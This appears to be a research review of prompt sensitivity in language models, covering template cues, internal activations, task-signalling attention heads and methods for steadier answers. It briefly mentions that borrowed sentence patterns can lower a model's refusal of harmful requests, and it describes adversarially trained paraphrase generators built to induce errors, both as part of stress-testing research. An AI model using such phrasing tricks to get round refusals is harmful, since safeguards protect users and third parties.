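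Tests with paraphrases give some evidence that the larger models relied less on the exact template. In-domain accuracy on paraphrases rose from 53 per cent in the smallest model to 84 per cent in the largest. But the largest model's accuracy fell to 50 per cent when the paraphrase came from another domain's template, so the wording still affected its answers.

The experiment shows that OLMo-2 can learn to use a template as a cue when the training data make it reliable. It can't show that pretraining produces similar associations, because fine-tuning created this one. Templates are less reliable cues in natural text, where questions about countries come in many forms and most sentence patterns are used for many topics.

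### Templates in real training data

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the same effect outside their artificial dataset, using FlanV2, a collection of instruction-tuning examples that combines tasks with a fixed set of templates. One task was to classify the sentiment of short texts (Sentiment140). Another was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (E-SNLI).

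The researchers couldn't tell exactly which templates each model had seen with each example, so they tried every template. If the model answered correctly, they called the template in-domain for that example, and if it didn't, they called it cross-domain. They then tested the reworded versions of both groups. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for in-domain templates and the second is for cross-domain ones.

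| Model | Sentiment140, synonyms | Sentiment140, antonyms | E-SNLI, synonyms | E-SNLI, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85, 0.48 | 0.46, 0.33 | 0.61, 0.46 | 0.35, 0.29 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67, 0.22 | 0.84, 0.81 | 0.53, 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00, 0.44 | 0.50, 0.44 | 0.53, 0.22 | 0.58, 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69, 0.36 | 0.50, 0.14 | 0.44, 0.21 | 0.89, 0.72 |

Most figures dropped from one group of templates to the other, partly because of how the researchers formed the groups. If a model answers correctly with one template and incorrectly with another, slight rewordings of the first will probably do better than slight rewordings of the second. That would happen whatever caused the original difference, including a confusing instruction or a mistake in reading the answer. The test therefore confirms that a model's answers depend on the template, but not that the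 model associates the template with a domain.

No single explanation easily covers all the results, either. On E-SNLI, Llama-4-Maverick's scores barely changed, and GPT-4o did better with antonyms than with synonyms. OLMo-2-7B, the only model known to have trained on both datasets, did well on Sentiment140 with in-domain synonyms but poorly with antonyms (0.46) and disfluent prompts (0.15). The researchers say this looks more like reliance on particular words than on syntax.

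Some of the samples may be very small. Llama-4-Maverick's four in-domain scores on Sentiment140 are 0.33, 0.67, 0.83 and 0.50, all multiples of one sixth. GPT-4o-mini's are all multiples of one eighth. If this is because the models were tested on only six and eight prompts, a single answer could change a score by more than 12 percentage points.

Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they couldn't confirm what data those models were trained on. They didn't test reasoning models. They also found that a borrowed sentence pattern can make a model less likely to refuse a harmful request.

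### Knowing the numbers but choosing the wrong river

A model can rely on surface cues even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* asked ten models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, to compare quantities such as the lengths of two rivers or the populations of two cities. It also asked each model for the two figures separately. Comparing those figures gave the right answer substantially more often than the model's direct choice did.

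The study looked for three cues that might explain the wrong choices. One was the order of the names in the question. Another was popularity, estimated from page views, since a model might pick the more famous city as the larger one. The third was how closely a name was associated with words like "longest" or "shortest" in a separate collection of word vectors.

These cues often point to the right answer. Mount Everest is famous because it is the highest mountain, for example. The researchers therefore built a balanced set of questions in which each cue was right half the time and varied independently of the others. They measured each cue's influence with a risk ratio:

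risk ratio = accuracy when the cue favours the right answer / accuracy when it doesn't

Order was the strongest of the three cues in every model, though models differed in which position they favoured. Qwen3-1.7B's ratio for order was close to 2. A model would have a ratio of 2 if, for example, it were right 80 per cent of the time when the larger river came first and 40 per cent when it came second. The ratios for popularity were about 1.1 to 1.25, and those for word association about 1.05 to 1.15.

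The effect of order can lead a model to give different answers to "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" and "Which river is longer, the Nile or the Danube?" The two questions mean the same thing and both wordings are equally ordinary, so the rarity of one version can't explain the difference.

Larger models made better use of their own figures. For the smallest models, a simple formula based only on the three cues predicted their choices better than their figures did. The largest models were more likely to follow their figures when the figures were accurate or far apart. Asking for the smaller item instead of the larger one also tended to reduce accuracy, but the difference was negligible in Qwen3-32B.

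The gap between knowledge and choice may be somewhat exaggerated. When a reply contained several numbers, the scoring program used the one closest to the truth, which made the models' figures look more accurate. Comparing two rivers directly was also the harder task, because a model had to find both lengths and compare them before naming one, without writing anything down.

When the Qwen3 models could reason in writing before answering, their accuracy rose by five to nine points, and their choices agreed with their separately stated figures more often, though still far from always. In many of the written explanations that the researchers read, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to support it. The study examined only the models' output, so it doesn't show whether a model that chose the wrong river had retrieved both lengths internally and failed to use them,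 or had never retrieved them.

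## What rewording a prompt changes inside the model

Surface cues may explain some inconsistent answers, but researchers can't tell from a model's output where or how a change of wording takes effect. They therefore run the model on two versions of a prompt, compare its internal activations and try to identify which differences change the answer.

### A limit on how much an answer can change

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, started with the distance between the hidden states of two equivalent prompts. They treat the rest of the model, from a given layer upwards, as a function that turns a hidden state into the log probability of one particular next token, such as the letter of the right answer. If the two prompts produce the hidden states h₀ and h₁ at that layer, the slope of the function at h₀ gives an estimate of the change:

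log P(answer | h₁) − log P(answer | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient g has one entry for each number in the hidden state, equal to the rate at which the log probability changes as that number increases. The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. The estimate is "first-order" because it treats the gradient as constant between h₀ and h₁.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. This gives an upper bound on the change:

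|change in log probability| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖, to first order

If the gradient or the distance is small enough, the model must give the answer nearly the same probability under both wordings. The table shows invented examples where each hidden state has only two numbers. The gradient is (0.3, −0.4), with length 0.5.

| Difference between the hidden states | Distance | Upper bound | Estimated change |
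|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (40, 30) | 50 | 25 | 0 |

In the first row, the difference points the same way as the gradient, so the change reaches the bound. A rise of 0.25 in the natural log of the answer's probability multiplies that probability by about 1.28. In the last two rows, the difference is perpendicular to the gradient, so the estimated change is zero at either distance.

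Liu and Chu measured gradients and distances in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, the largest with about four billion parameters. They combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts from ARC-Challenge grew from close to 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank in later layers, but not enough to offset the growing distance, so the upper bound rose, as it tended to do through the layers of every model.

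For comparison, Liu and Chu trained ResNet-101, an image classifier, to sort pictures into ten classes. The network's representations of pictures in the same class moved closer together through the first three of its four stages. Liu and Chu conclude that language models instead move the representations of equivalent prompts farther apart, and that the resulting high bound makes it hard for the answers to stay the same.

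### Why distance alone explains little

The actual change in log probability can be much smaller than the upper bound, because the bound ignores the direction of the difference between the hidden states. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, and two random directions in such a space are almost perpendicular. With 3,000 numbers, a difference in a random direction would typically change the log probability by only about 2 per cent of the bound. The differences between prompts aren't random, so this figure may not hold for them.

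The first-order estimate is also reliable only for small distances, and 70 may be far too large. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors. If the slope changes a lot between the two hidden states, the real change could exceed the supposed bound.

The distances for the language models can't be compared directly with those for the image classifier. Liu and Chu rescaled the image vectors to length 1 before measuring distances. They can't have done this for the language models, because some of the distances they report are greater than 2, the maximum for two vectors of length 1. Each layer of a language model adds its output to the hidden state, so the vectors may get longer, which would increase the distance between them even if the angle stayed the same. For example, two vectors at an angle of 30 degrees are 0.52 apart if both have length 1, but 52 apart if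 both have length 100.

Some of the results look like changes of scale. In several GPT-2 and Pythia models, the distance dropped suddenly at certain layers while the gradient jumped. If a layer shrank every hidden state to a tenth of its length, the distance would fall tenfold and the gradient would rise tenfold. The bound depends on their product, which would stay the same, so the rise in the bound is better evidence than the rise in distance.

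Even a rising bound may have an ordinary cause. A model predicts the next token from the hidden state of the last one, and many of the prompts end with the same text, "Answer:". In the first layers, the hidden state of that last token is nearly the same whatever came before it. It then changes as attention heads bring in information from the rest of the prompt, which the model needs to answer.

To show that models separate equivalent prompts, researchers would need to compare the distance between two wordings of one question with the distance between two different questions. Equivalent prompts could move apart and still be much closer to each other than to any other prompt. Liu and Chu themselves cite a 2025 study by Xinbo Wu and Lav Varshney that found language models tend to cluster inputs from the same task.

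Log-likelihood scores can also depend on how the template ends. Some templates end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last answer option, where a line break may be a more likely next token than a letter. This may partly explain why, in nine of the 11 models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the answer token's score than the question did.

Liu and Chu also found that, in most cases, typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases that replaced one to three words. They infer that typing errors are the most likely to change an answer, but this comparison measured only how far the hidden state moved.

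### Copying one prompt's hidden state into another

Liu and Chu also forced the distance to zero. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from the equivalent prompt, and ran the later layers on the replacement. The table shows the results for Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge. The last column converts the average difference into a ratio of probabilities, assuming natural logs.

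| Where they copied the state | Average difference in log probability | Equivalent ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | 12.1 |
| A quarter of the way through the layers | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three-quarters of the way | 0.73 | 2.1 |

Copying reduced the difference between the answers in every model and on every benchmark, and by more at deeper layers. This is causal evidence that the copied hidden state carries much of the effect of the wording. It isn't evidence that distance itself matters, because copying replaces everything in the state, including whatever determines the answer. A better test would remove only the part of the difference between the hidden states perpendicular to the gradient. If distance itself mattered, this should also make the answers more alike.

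One would also expect the effect to be stronger at deeper layers in any model. The later layers must still have had access to some of the first prompt, since otherwise the difference would have fallen to zero. Copying at a deeper layer leaves fewer layers in which the model can bring that information back. If researchers replaced the last token's state after the final layer, the two outputs would be identical by definition.

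### Answers that part in late layers

The logit lens, a technique from 2020, gives a rough view of how an answer develops across a model's layers. It applies the model's readout, which normally turns the final hidden state into token probabilities, to the hidden state of an earlier layer. Researchers can then see which answer the model would favour if it stopped at that layer.

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a question that a model answered correctly until they paraphrased it. At each layer, they compared the log probabilities of the first tokens of the right and wrong answers. In the later layers, the right answer's token became more likely relative to the wrong answer's with the original question, but less likely with the paraphrase.

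That result is correlational and comes from a single illustrated case. It also doesn't show that the two wordings first diverged in the later layers. The lens uses a readout trained on the final layer, so it could miss a difference that earlier layers represent in another form.

The paraphrase came from a model that Yu and colleagues trained to write rewordings that cause factual errors. They tested each target model on questions it had already answered correctly, and counted a failure only if DeepSeek-V3 judged the paraphrase equivalent to the original question. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, one paraphrase made Qwen2.5-3B fail on 40 per cent of these questions and GPT-5 on 10 per cent. With five attempts per question, the failure rates rose to 87 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B and 26 per cent for GPT-5.

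These results come from deliberately difficult paraphrases. The training rewarded any rewording that the judge accepted and that produced a wrong answer, so some may have subtly changed the question. But the harmful paraphrases had similar word counts and dependency-tree depths to the harmless ones, so longer or more deeply nested sentences don't explain the failures.

### One comparison in two formats

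Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a single question, "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" The model answered correctly in a plain format but wrongly when the prompt labelled the question "Q" and the answer "A". Using a logit lens, Sandoval found that the two runs diverged at layer 25 of 32. At that layer, the token "9" had a probability of 22 per cent in the plain format and 0.3 per cent in the Q/A format, where "both" was the most likely token.

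Sandoval treats "9" as the start of the right answer, but the wrong answer, "9.11", also starts with "9". The difference at layer 25 therefore suggests that one run was about to output a number, but it doesn't show whether that number was the right one. This part of the study is also only correlational.

The causal part used activation patching. Copying the attention output of layer 10 from the working format into the failing one corrected the answer, and copying it in the other direction produced the error. Patching layer 9 or 11 instead didn't help. If this result holds up, the patch that corrects the answer is 15 layers earlier than the first clear difference visible with the lens.

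Copying whole layers around layer 25 produced gibberish. The prompts had different lengths, and the code copied states between positions with the same number, even where those positions held different words. This mismatch is a possible explanation for the gibberish, and a simpler one than Sandoval's suggestion that the two formats use incompatible representations.

Another observation shows why researchers need interventions to identify causes. Layer 10 gave 76 per cent of its attention to tokens that belong to the format in the failing format and 59 per cent in the working one. The error remained when Sandoval varied this share between 40 and 60 per cent, so the difference in attention apparently did not cause it.

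The study needs replication before anyone relies on the details. It reports 1,000 successful repairs out of 1,000, but the model ran at a temperature of zero, so repeating the same prompt added almost no information. Sandoval tested five pairs of numbers, and only two produced the error. The repair worked on one of those two, although the text gives a success rate of 80 per cent. An appendix lists the "Q" and "A" format as the one that works, which contradicts the main text.

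Any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads can reportedly repair the answer, while no combination of odd-numbered heads can. Head numbering is largely arbitrary, so there is no obvious reason for training to produce this difference.

### Tracing the effect of grammar on opinions

The closest test of grammatical rewording is *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026). The researchers asked models to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed with 239 policy statements, such as that event organisers should be able to request a vaccination certificate upon entry. They used a language model to rewrite the statements in four ways meant to preserve their meaning, and checked every result by hand.

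| Rewrite | Example |
|---|---|
| Active to passive, or the reverse | "… to be requested by organizers" |
| It-cleft | "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers …" |
| Wh-cleft | "What the organizers of events should be able to request is …" |
| Support verb | "make a request for" in place of "request" |

They sampled 30 answers to each wording and averaged them. The next table gives the typical difference, in points on the seven-point scale, between the average answers to the original and the rewritten statement. These figures come from the variances Huang and colleagues report.

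| Model | Passive | It-cleft | Wh-cleft | Support verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.20 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

Random sampling can't explain most of these shifts. The larger model in each family shifted less, but it also gave more answers near the neutral midpoint, where there is less opinion to change.

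Clefts can also change the meaning slightly. "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers should be able to request" suggests that they should be able to request this and not something else, so a careful reader might agree with the original statement but not with the cleft. This objection applies less to the passive results, although some of the passive sentences are awkward.

To find where the shift could be undone, Huang and colleagues patched activations from the original statement into the run on the rewritten one. They changed only the last position of the prompt, just before the answer, so the two statements didn't have to match word by word. They then compared the probabilities of the seven possible answers with those for the original statement:

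restoration = (distance before patching − distance after patching) / distance before patching

The distance is the average number of points by which probability must move to turn one set of answers into the other. If the original statement always gets a 6 and the rewritten one always gets a 4, the distance is 2. If patching changes the rewritten statement's answer to 5, the distance falls to 1 and the restoration is 0.5.

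Patching the full output of middle and late layers restored the original answers best. Patching the output of only one of a layer's two main components, attention or feed-forward, worked much less well. These causal results show where the researchers could reverse the shift, without establishing where it began. Huang and colleagues make the same distinction.

As in the experiment by Liu and Chu, some of the success at late layers is automatic, because replacing the last position's state at the top layer replaces the answer. The layer where restoration first becomes strong is more informative than the rise itself. The patterns were similar for all kinds of rewrite, including negations, which reverse the meaning. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared mechanism, but it may only reflect that every answer passes through the same final states.

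The evidence on grammatical rewrites that preserve meaning is also narrow. In the larger models and for some rewrites, too few opinions changed sides for patching to be useful, so the researchers patched passives and both kinds of cleft in Gemma-3-4B, but only it-clefts in Qwen3-4B.

### Vectors that trigger a task

Late hidden states contain so much information that copying them can't show which part the wording affected. Another approach looks for the model's representation of the task. If a prompt names a country, the task might be to give its capital, its currency or a translation.

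Users can specify a task, such as naming a country's capital, with an instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") or with examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). In 2023 and 2024, research groups led by Roee Hendel and Eric Todd found that a model given examples forms a vector that can trigger that task in a new prompt. Todd's group, which called these function vectors, computed each one by averaging the outputs of certain attention heads over many prompts for the same task and adding the averages together. When the group inserted the antonym vector into a prompt containing only one word, the model tended to produce that word's opposite.

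The model's later layers compute the answer, which the function vector doesn't contain. For example, the same antonym vector works for many words with different opposites.

According to Yang and colleagues, Guy Davidson and others reported in 2025 that instructions produce function vectors through a mostly different set of attention heads than examples do. A model could therefore fail at a task when prompted in one style but not the other, because the two prompts depend on different components.

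### Heads that name the task

Yang and colleagues looked instead for components that both prompting styles share. They tested 13 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 17 simple tasks such as naming capitals, antonyms, plurals and the producers of products. Performance depended heavily on the prompt. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on antonyms could differ by a factor of four between prompts.

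To find lexical task heads, they applied the readout to each attention head's output and listed the ten tokens with the highest scores. They compared these with a list of words that describe the task, such as "city" and "capital", or "opposite" and "reverse". A head qualified for a prompt if at least one of its ten tokens was on the list, and for a prompting style if it qualified for at least 10 per cent of the prompts in that style.

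This is a loose criterion, and the choice of words could affect which heads pass it. Yang and colleagues tried other thresholds and also had language models write the word lists, which produced comparable heads. But the method can find only heads whose output can be translated into words, so it would miss a task representation in any other form.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73 per cent of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples. Copying words from the prompt can't explain these shared heads. Instructions often name the task, so a head could qualify by copying a word such as "capital", but a list of examples such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul" contains neither "capital" nor "city".

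The same heads can contribute to different tasks. For example, the layer-16 head that gives words for cities in prompts about capitals gives words for companies when the task is to name a producer. Similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual question, share many of their heads, more than unrelated tasks do.

Lexical task heads are also largely separate from the heads that produce function vectors, which explains how Yang and colleagues could find mostly shared heads while Davidson's group found mostly different ones. A model may represent the same task in more than one way, and only some of those representations depend on the prompting style.

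To test whether the heads affect answers, the researchers used prompts with no task information, such as "Japan:". They replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with the heads' average outputs on prompts that specified the task, multiplied by a scaling factor. Averaging over many countries kept the answer for any one country out of the replacement outputs.

The model then began to name capitals. Activations from instructions and from examples had similar effects, while activations from a related task, naming currencies, did not. Patching recovered between 10 and 90 per cent of the model's normal performance, depending on the task. The heads therefore affect answers, but for some tasks they account for only a small part of that performance.

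### Weak signals

On average, fewer lexical task heads were active under failing prompts, and their outputs were smaller. Adding examples to a prompt had the opposite effect. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active heads or the strength of their output.

These correlations don't isolate the effect of wording. A prompt can fail because its wording is unhelpful or because it asks about something obscure. If the signal is weaker for obscure products, for example, it would differ between successful and failing prompts even if every instruction were worded identically.

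The researchers got stronger evidence by intervening on prompts that the model had answered wrongly. They replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with scaled-up averages from successful prompts, which corrected some of the answers. Retrieval heads are attention heads whose output decodes into the answer itself. As the intervention strengthened the task signal, more of them produced the right answer, and each gave it a higher score.

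It is therefore plausible that lexical task heads signal the kind of answer needed, and retrieval heads then select that answer from many facts about the subject. When the signal is weak, the model may instead answer with something strongly associated with the subject, as with *The Blues Brothers* and the Bluesmobile.

But a successful repair doesn't prove that a weak signal caused the original failure. A strong enough task signal might correct an answer that went wrong for some other reason, just as a clearer instruction might. A repair supports the missing-signal explanation if it works when the signal is scaled only to its normal level in successful prompts. When a prompt needs much more than that, something else was probably wrong too.

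A signal that is too strong can also harm the output. In a test with programming problems, Yang and colleagues amplified heads associated with Python while the model was writing JavaScript. The model continued in JavaScript when the amplification factor was small, switched to Python 90 per cent of the time when it was moderate, and only repeated the word "Python" when it was large.

### Competing tasks

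Sometimes a prompt activates a second task that competes with the intended one. Yang and colleagues tested this with lists of products and their producers that included a misleading pair, the missile Hwasong-6 and North Korea. For comparison, they asked about the same products using lists of the same length in which every pair clearly linked a product to a company.

The misleading lists tended to activate fewer heads for naming producers, and less strongly. The heads for naming countries were more active than in the control lists. The researchers found a similar pattern in a task with lists of numbers, but they describe these analyses as exploratory.

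One way to understand the competition is to treat each example as evidence about the task. Yang and colleagues connect their results to a 2025 proposal by Eric Bigelow and others that models update their beliefs about a task in roughly this way:

odds after the examples = odds before × likelihood ratio of each example

Suppose the model starts out treating naming producers and naming countries as equally likely tasks. With invented numbers, the pair "Siri: Apple" might be 20 times as likely if the task is naming producers as if it is naming countries, and the pair with North Korea might be 40 times as likely if the task is naming countries as if it is naming producers. The odds of producers against countries are then 1 × 20 × 1/40, or 1 to 2, so the model would favour countries.

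A reworded instruction could affect the model in the same way if it contains a word the model associates with a different task, but Yang and colleagues tested ambiguity only in examples.

### What task signals leave unexplained

The 17 main tasks have short answers, often a single word, and are easy to describe with a word such as "capital" or "opposite". Three other tasks combine two steps, such as finding the country a park is in and then that country's capital. On these, patching the heads for both steps recovered between 12 and 50 per cent of performance. It isn't clear what a lexical task head would look like for a request to assess an argument or summarise a contract.

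A weak task signal could explain why a model gives the wrong kind of answer, such as a film instead of a company. It explains less well why a model names the wrong river as the longer one, since the answer is still a river. It also doesn't obviously explain why putting a statement in the passive changes a model's rating of it, since the request to rate the statement stays the same.

The largest open question is why the heads are less active for some wordings than for others. Yang and colleagues show that the heads' activity varies between prompts, but they don't trace the cause. It might be an unfamiliar phrase, a difference in how the model represents the sentence's grammar, or a tendency learned in instruction tuning.

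Researchers could test whether a grammatical representation is linked to a failure under rewording by giving a model two instructions that differ only in grammar, where it succeeds on one and fails on the other. They would then copy the activations of components that come before the attention heads from the successful run into the failing one. If copying the activations of a component that represents grammar restored both the heads' activity and the correct answer, that would be evidence of the link.

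## Methods that make answers steadier, and what they leave unexplained

Researchers can try to make a model's answers steadier without first finding out why they change. Some methods work while the model is answering, without changing its weights, and others train the model further. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews both kinds and reports that ordinary instruction tuning raises average performance but leaves prompt sensitivity largely intact.

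### Averaging over several wordings

The simplest remedy is to ask the same question in several wordings and combine the answers. For a question with fixed answer options, a template ensemble averages the probability of each option y over N templates and picks the option with the highest average:

average score of y = (1/N) × Σ p(y | question, template i)

Majority voting picks the most common answer across wordings, so it also works with models that return only text. The table gives invented probabilities of the right answer to three questions, each with two options.

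| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Average | Result by averaging | Result by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.63 | Right | Right |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.43 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.42 | Wrong | Right |

Both methods help with question 1, where only wording C fails. On question 2, most wordings lead to the same error, so combining them always gives that wrong answer, even to a user who would have chosen wording C and gotten the right one. On question 3, one very bad wording makes averaging give the wrong answer, but voting still gives the right one.

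If five wordings each had an independent 70 per cent chance of producing the right answer, a majority vote would be right 84 per cent of the time, but only 32 per cent of the time if each had a 40 per cent chance. In practice the errors aren't independent, because the same model answers every time. For the models that chose the longer river partly by the order of the names and partly by fame, averaging over both orders would cancel the effect of order but not the effect of fame, since every wording names the same two rivers.

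*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested averaging across wordings on models that score how well a robot is carrying out a written instruction. Averaging reduced both errors and inconsistencies, but noticeable inconsistency remained, and each extra wording required another run of the model.

### Calibrating answer probabilities

A template may push a model towards one answer whatever the question, for instance towards "positive" for every film review. Batch calibration estimates this push from a batch of B questions and subtracts it:

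calibrated score of y = log p(y | x) − (1/B) × Σ log p(y | xᵢ), summed over the batch

The next table shows invented log odds of "positive" against "negative" for four reviews. A number above zero means that the model answers "positive".

| Review | Wording A | Wording B | Either wording after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.55 |
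| 4 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.85 |
| Average | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

Before calibration, the model calls all four reviews positive under wording A but only two under wording B. Calibration removes the disagreement because the model's scores under the two wordings differ by the same amount for every review. It couldn't remove a difference that affected some reviews more than others. And if all four reviews were positive, calibration would turn two of the right answers under wording A into wrong ones.

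### Training on varied wordings

Template augmentation fine-tunes a model on the same examples in many templates, so that no single template is a reliable cue to the answer. Consistency training adds a penalty for giving different answers to two versions of a prompt. In a version that Yao Qiang and others proposed in 2024, called PPCL, the quantity to minimise is roughly:

loss = error on version 1 + error on version 2 + β × JS(P₁, P₂)

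P₁ and P₂ are the model's output probabilities under the two versions, and β sets the weight of the penalty. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when P₁ and P₂ are identical. If a model gives the right one of two options a probability of 0.8 under one wording and 0.4 under the other, the divergence is about 0.09. If it gives 0.4 under both, the divergence is zero even though the model prefers the wrong option. The error terms are meant to prevent this.

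An early test of this idea was *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023), which collected instructions for 75 tasks from 36 graduate students. Instruction-tuned models did consistently worse on instructions they had not seen in training. Penalizing disagreement between paraphrases helped consistently but modestly.

*Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoIN, which applies its training objective to hidden states instead of outputs. It pulls together the hidden states of equivalent instructions and pushes apart those of different ones. This raised accuracy on unseen variations of instructions by an average of 2.5 per cent. Of all these methods, CoIN comes closest to treating prompt sensitivity as a problem of representation.

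### A comparison on 52 tasks

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these methods on eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with one to nine billion parameters, using 19 multiple-choice tasks and 33 classification tasks. The ten prompt formats for each task differed only in layout, such as capitals, spacing, separators and the numbering of options, so the results may not carry over to paraphrases.

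The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two solved examples. A method counted as an improvement for a model if it significantly reduced the spread in accuracy between formats.

| Method | Models with a smaller spread than the baseline | Average accuracy compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | 6 of 8 | Higher in all eight models |
| Template ensemble (five formats) | 4 of 8 | Lower |
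| Fine-tuning on varied formats | 1 of 8, with a larger spread in one other | Much higher |

The template ensembles lost accuracy because a single bad format sometimes dragged down the average, as question 3 illustrates. Fine-tuning made the models much more accurate because it used labelled examples from the same tasks, but it hardly made them steadier. Adding a consistency penalty to the fine-tuning lowered accuracy and increased the spread in every model where Seleznyov and colleagues report the comparison.

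They also tried majority voting over formats on ten of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. The average spread fell from 3.2 to 1.8 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek-V3, while accuracy rose by 0.1 points in each. Some of the drop in spread comes from averaging itself. Averaging five independent scores cuts their standard deviation by just over half, and voting over formats cut the standard deviation by half in GPT-4.1 and by 40 per cent in DeepSeek-V3.

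The gains did not always hold when the data changed. Seleznyov and colleagues changed each task so that 90 per cent of the examples had the same right answer. Calibration then ranked below the two-example baseline on average, as expected, because it pushes answers towards an even split. Fine-tuning still ranked first, though its scores also dropped. But when the fine-tuning data came from a different collection of tasks, accuracy fell below the baseline.

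### Training for tasks the model hasn't seen

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tested training methods on paraphrased prompts and prompts with larger structural changes. They fine-tuned four base models, two small and two with eight billion parameters, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of tasks. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the right answer.

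Training on many templates mostly worked better than training on one, even when the single-template model trained for longer. The best schedule for the small models used one template in each batch, and it raised the score on the worst template from 0.21 to 0.36 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.31 to 0.45 for Qwen3-0.6B. But with Llama-3.1-8B, several multi-template methods significantly lowered the score on the worst template.

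PPCL and CoIN rarely did better than this simple schedule. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, where CoIN had the highest average score. Sadrieh and Štefánik didn't tune CoIN's own settings, so tuning them might improve its results. Under every method, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40 to 57 per cent of performance.

Seleznyov and colleagues found little benefit from varied formats, but their models were already instruction-tuned, and each prompt included two solved examples. Sadrieh and Štefánik started from base models, most of which could barely follow the prompts. Varied training may help more when a model is still learning to follow instructions.

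### Training on difficult paraphrases

Adversarial paraphrases can also serve as training data. Yu and colleagues first trained their generator to write varied rewordings that kept the meaning, before rewarding it for causing errors in Qwen2.5-3B. They then fine-tuned a different model, Qwen3-8B, on paraphrases of questions from SimpleQuestions.

The tests used questions from SimpleQuestions and PopQA, another set of factual questions, with up to eight new paraphrases of each. The table shows percentages before and after fine-tuning.

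| Questions | Source of the test paraphrases | Average accuracy | Right under every paraphrase | Right under at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | Yu and colleagues' generator | 21.2 → 26.4 | 6.1 → 16.9 | 38.3 → 35.4 |
| SimpleQuestions | DeepSeek-V3 | 21.6 → 26.3 | 5.7 → 18.3 | 42.0 → 36.0 |
| PopQA | Yu and colleagues' generator | 14.3 → 17.0 | 3.8 → 8.1 | 24.3 → 23.0 |
| PopQA | DeepSeek-V3 | 15.9 → 17.9 | 6.1 → 10.6 | 26.5 → 24.5 |

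In the second row, the share of questions that the model got right under some paraphrases and wrong under others fell from 36 to 18 per cent, so its answers became much steadier. But the share it never got right rose from 58 to 64 per cent. Fine-tuning apparently made the model settle on a wrong answer to some questions, as averaging does with question 2. Some of the correct answers it lost may have been lucky guesses, and average accuracy still rose in every test.

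The gains also appeared with paraphrases from two other models, so Qwen3-8B didn't just adapt to one generator's style. But the experiment compared the fine-tuned model only with the original, so it doesn't show whether adversarial paraphrases work better than the same number of ordinary ones, or how much of the gain comes from practice at short factual questions. Yu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

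### Steadier judges

Subasic and colleagues combined the scores that model judges gave under five wordings of their instructions. The table shows how well the results correlated with human scores on three datasets. "Consensus" means that more than half of the wordings produced the same score.

| Dataset | Original prompt alone | Most common score | Average | Consensus cases only | Consensus if there is one, otherwise the average |
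|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Subasic and colleagues recommend the consensus rule, which had the highest correlation on all three datasets. But it gives no score when the wordings disagree, and those are probably the harder cases. Among the methods that score every case, plain averaging did best on two of the three datasets.

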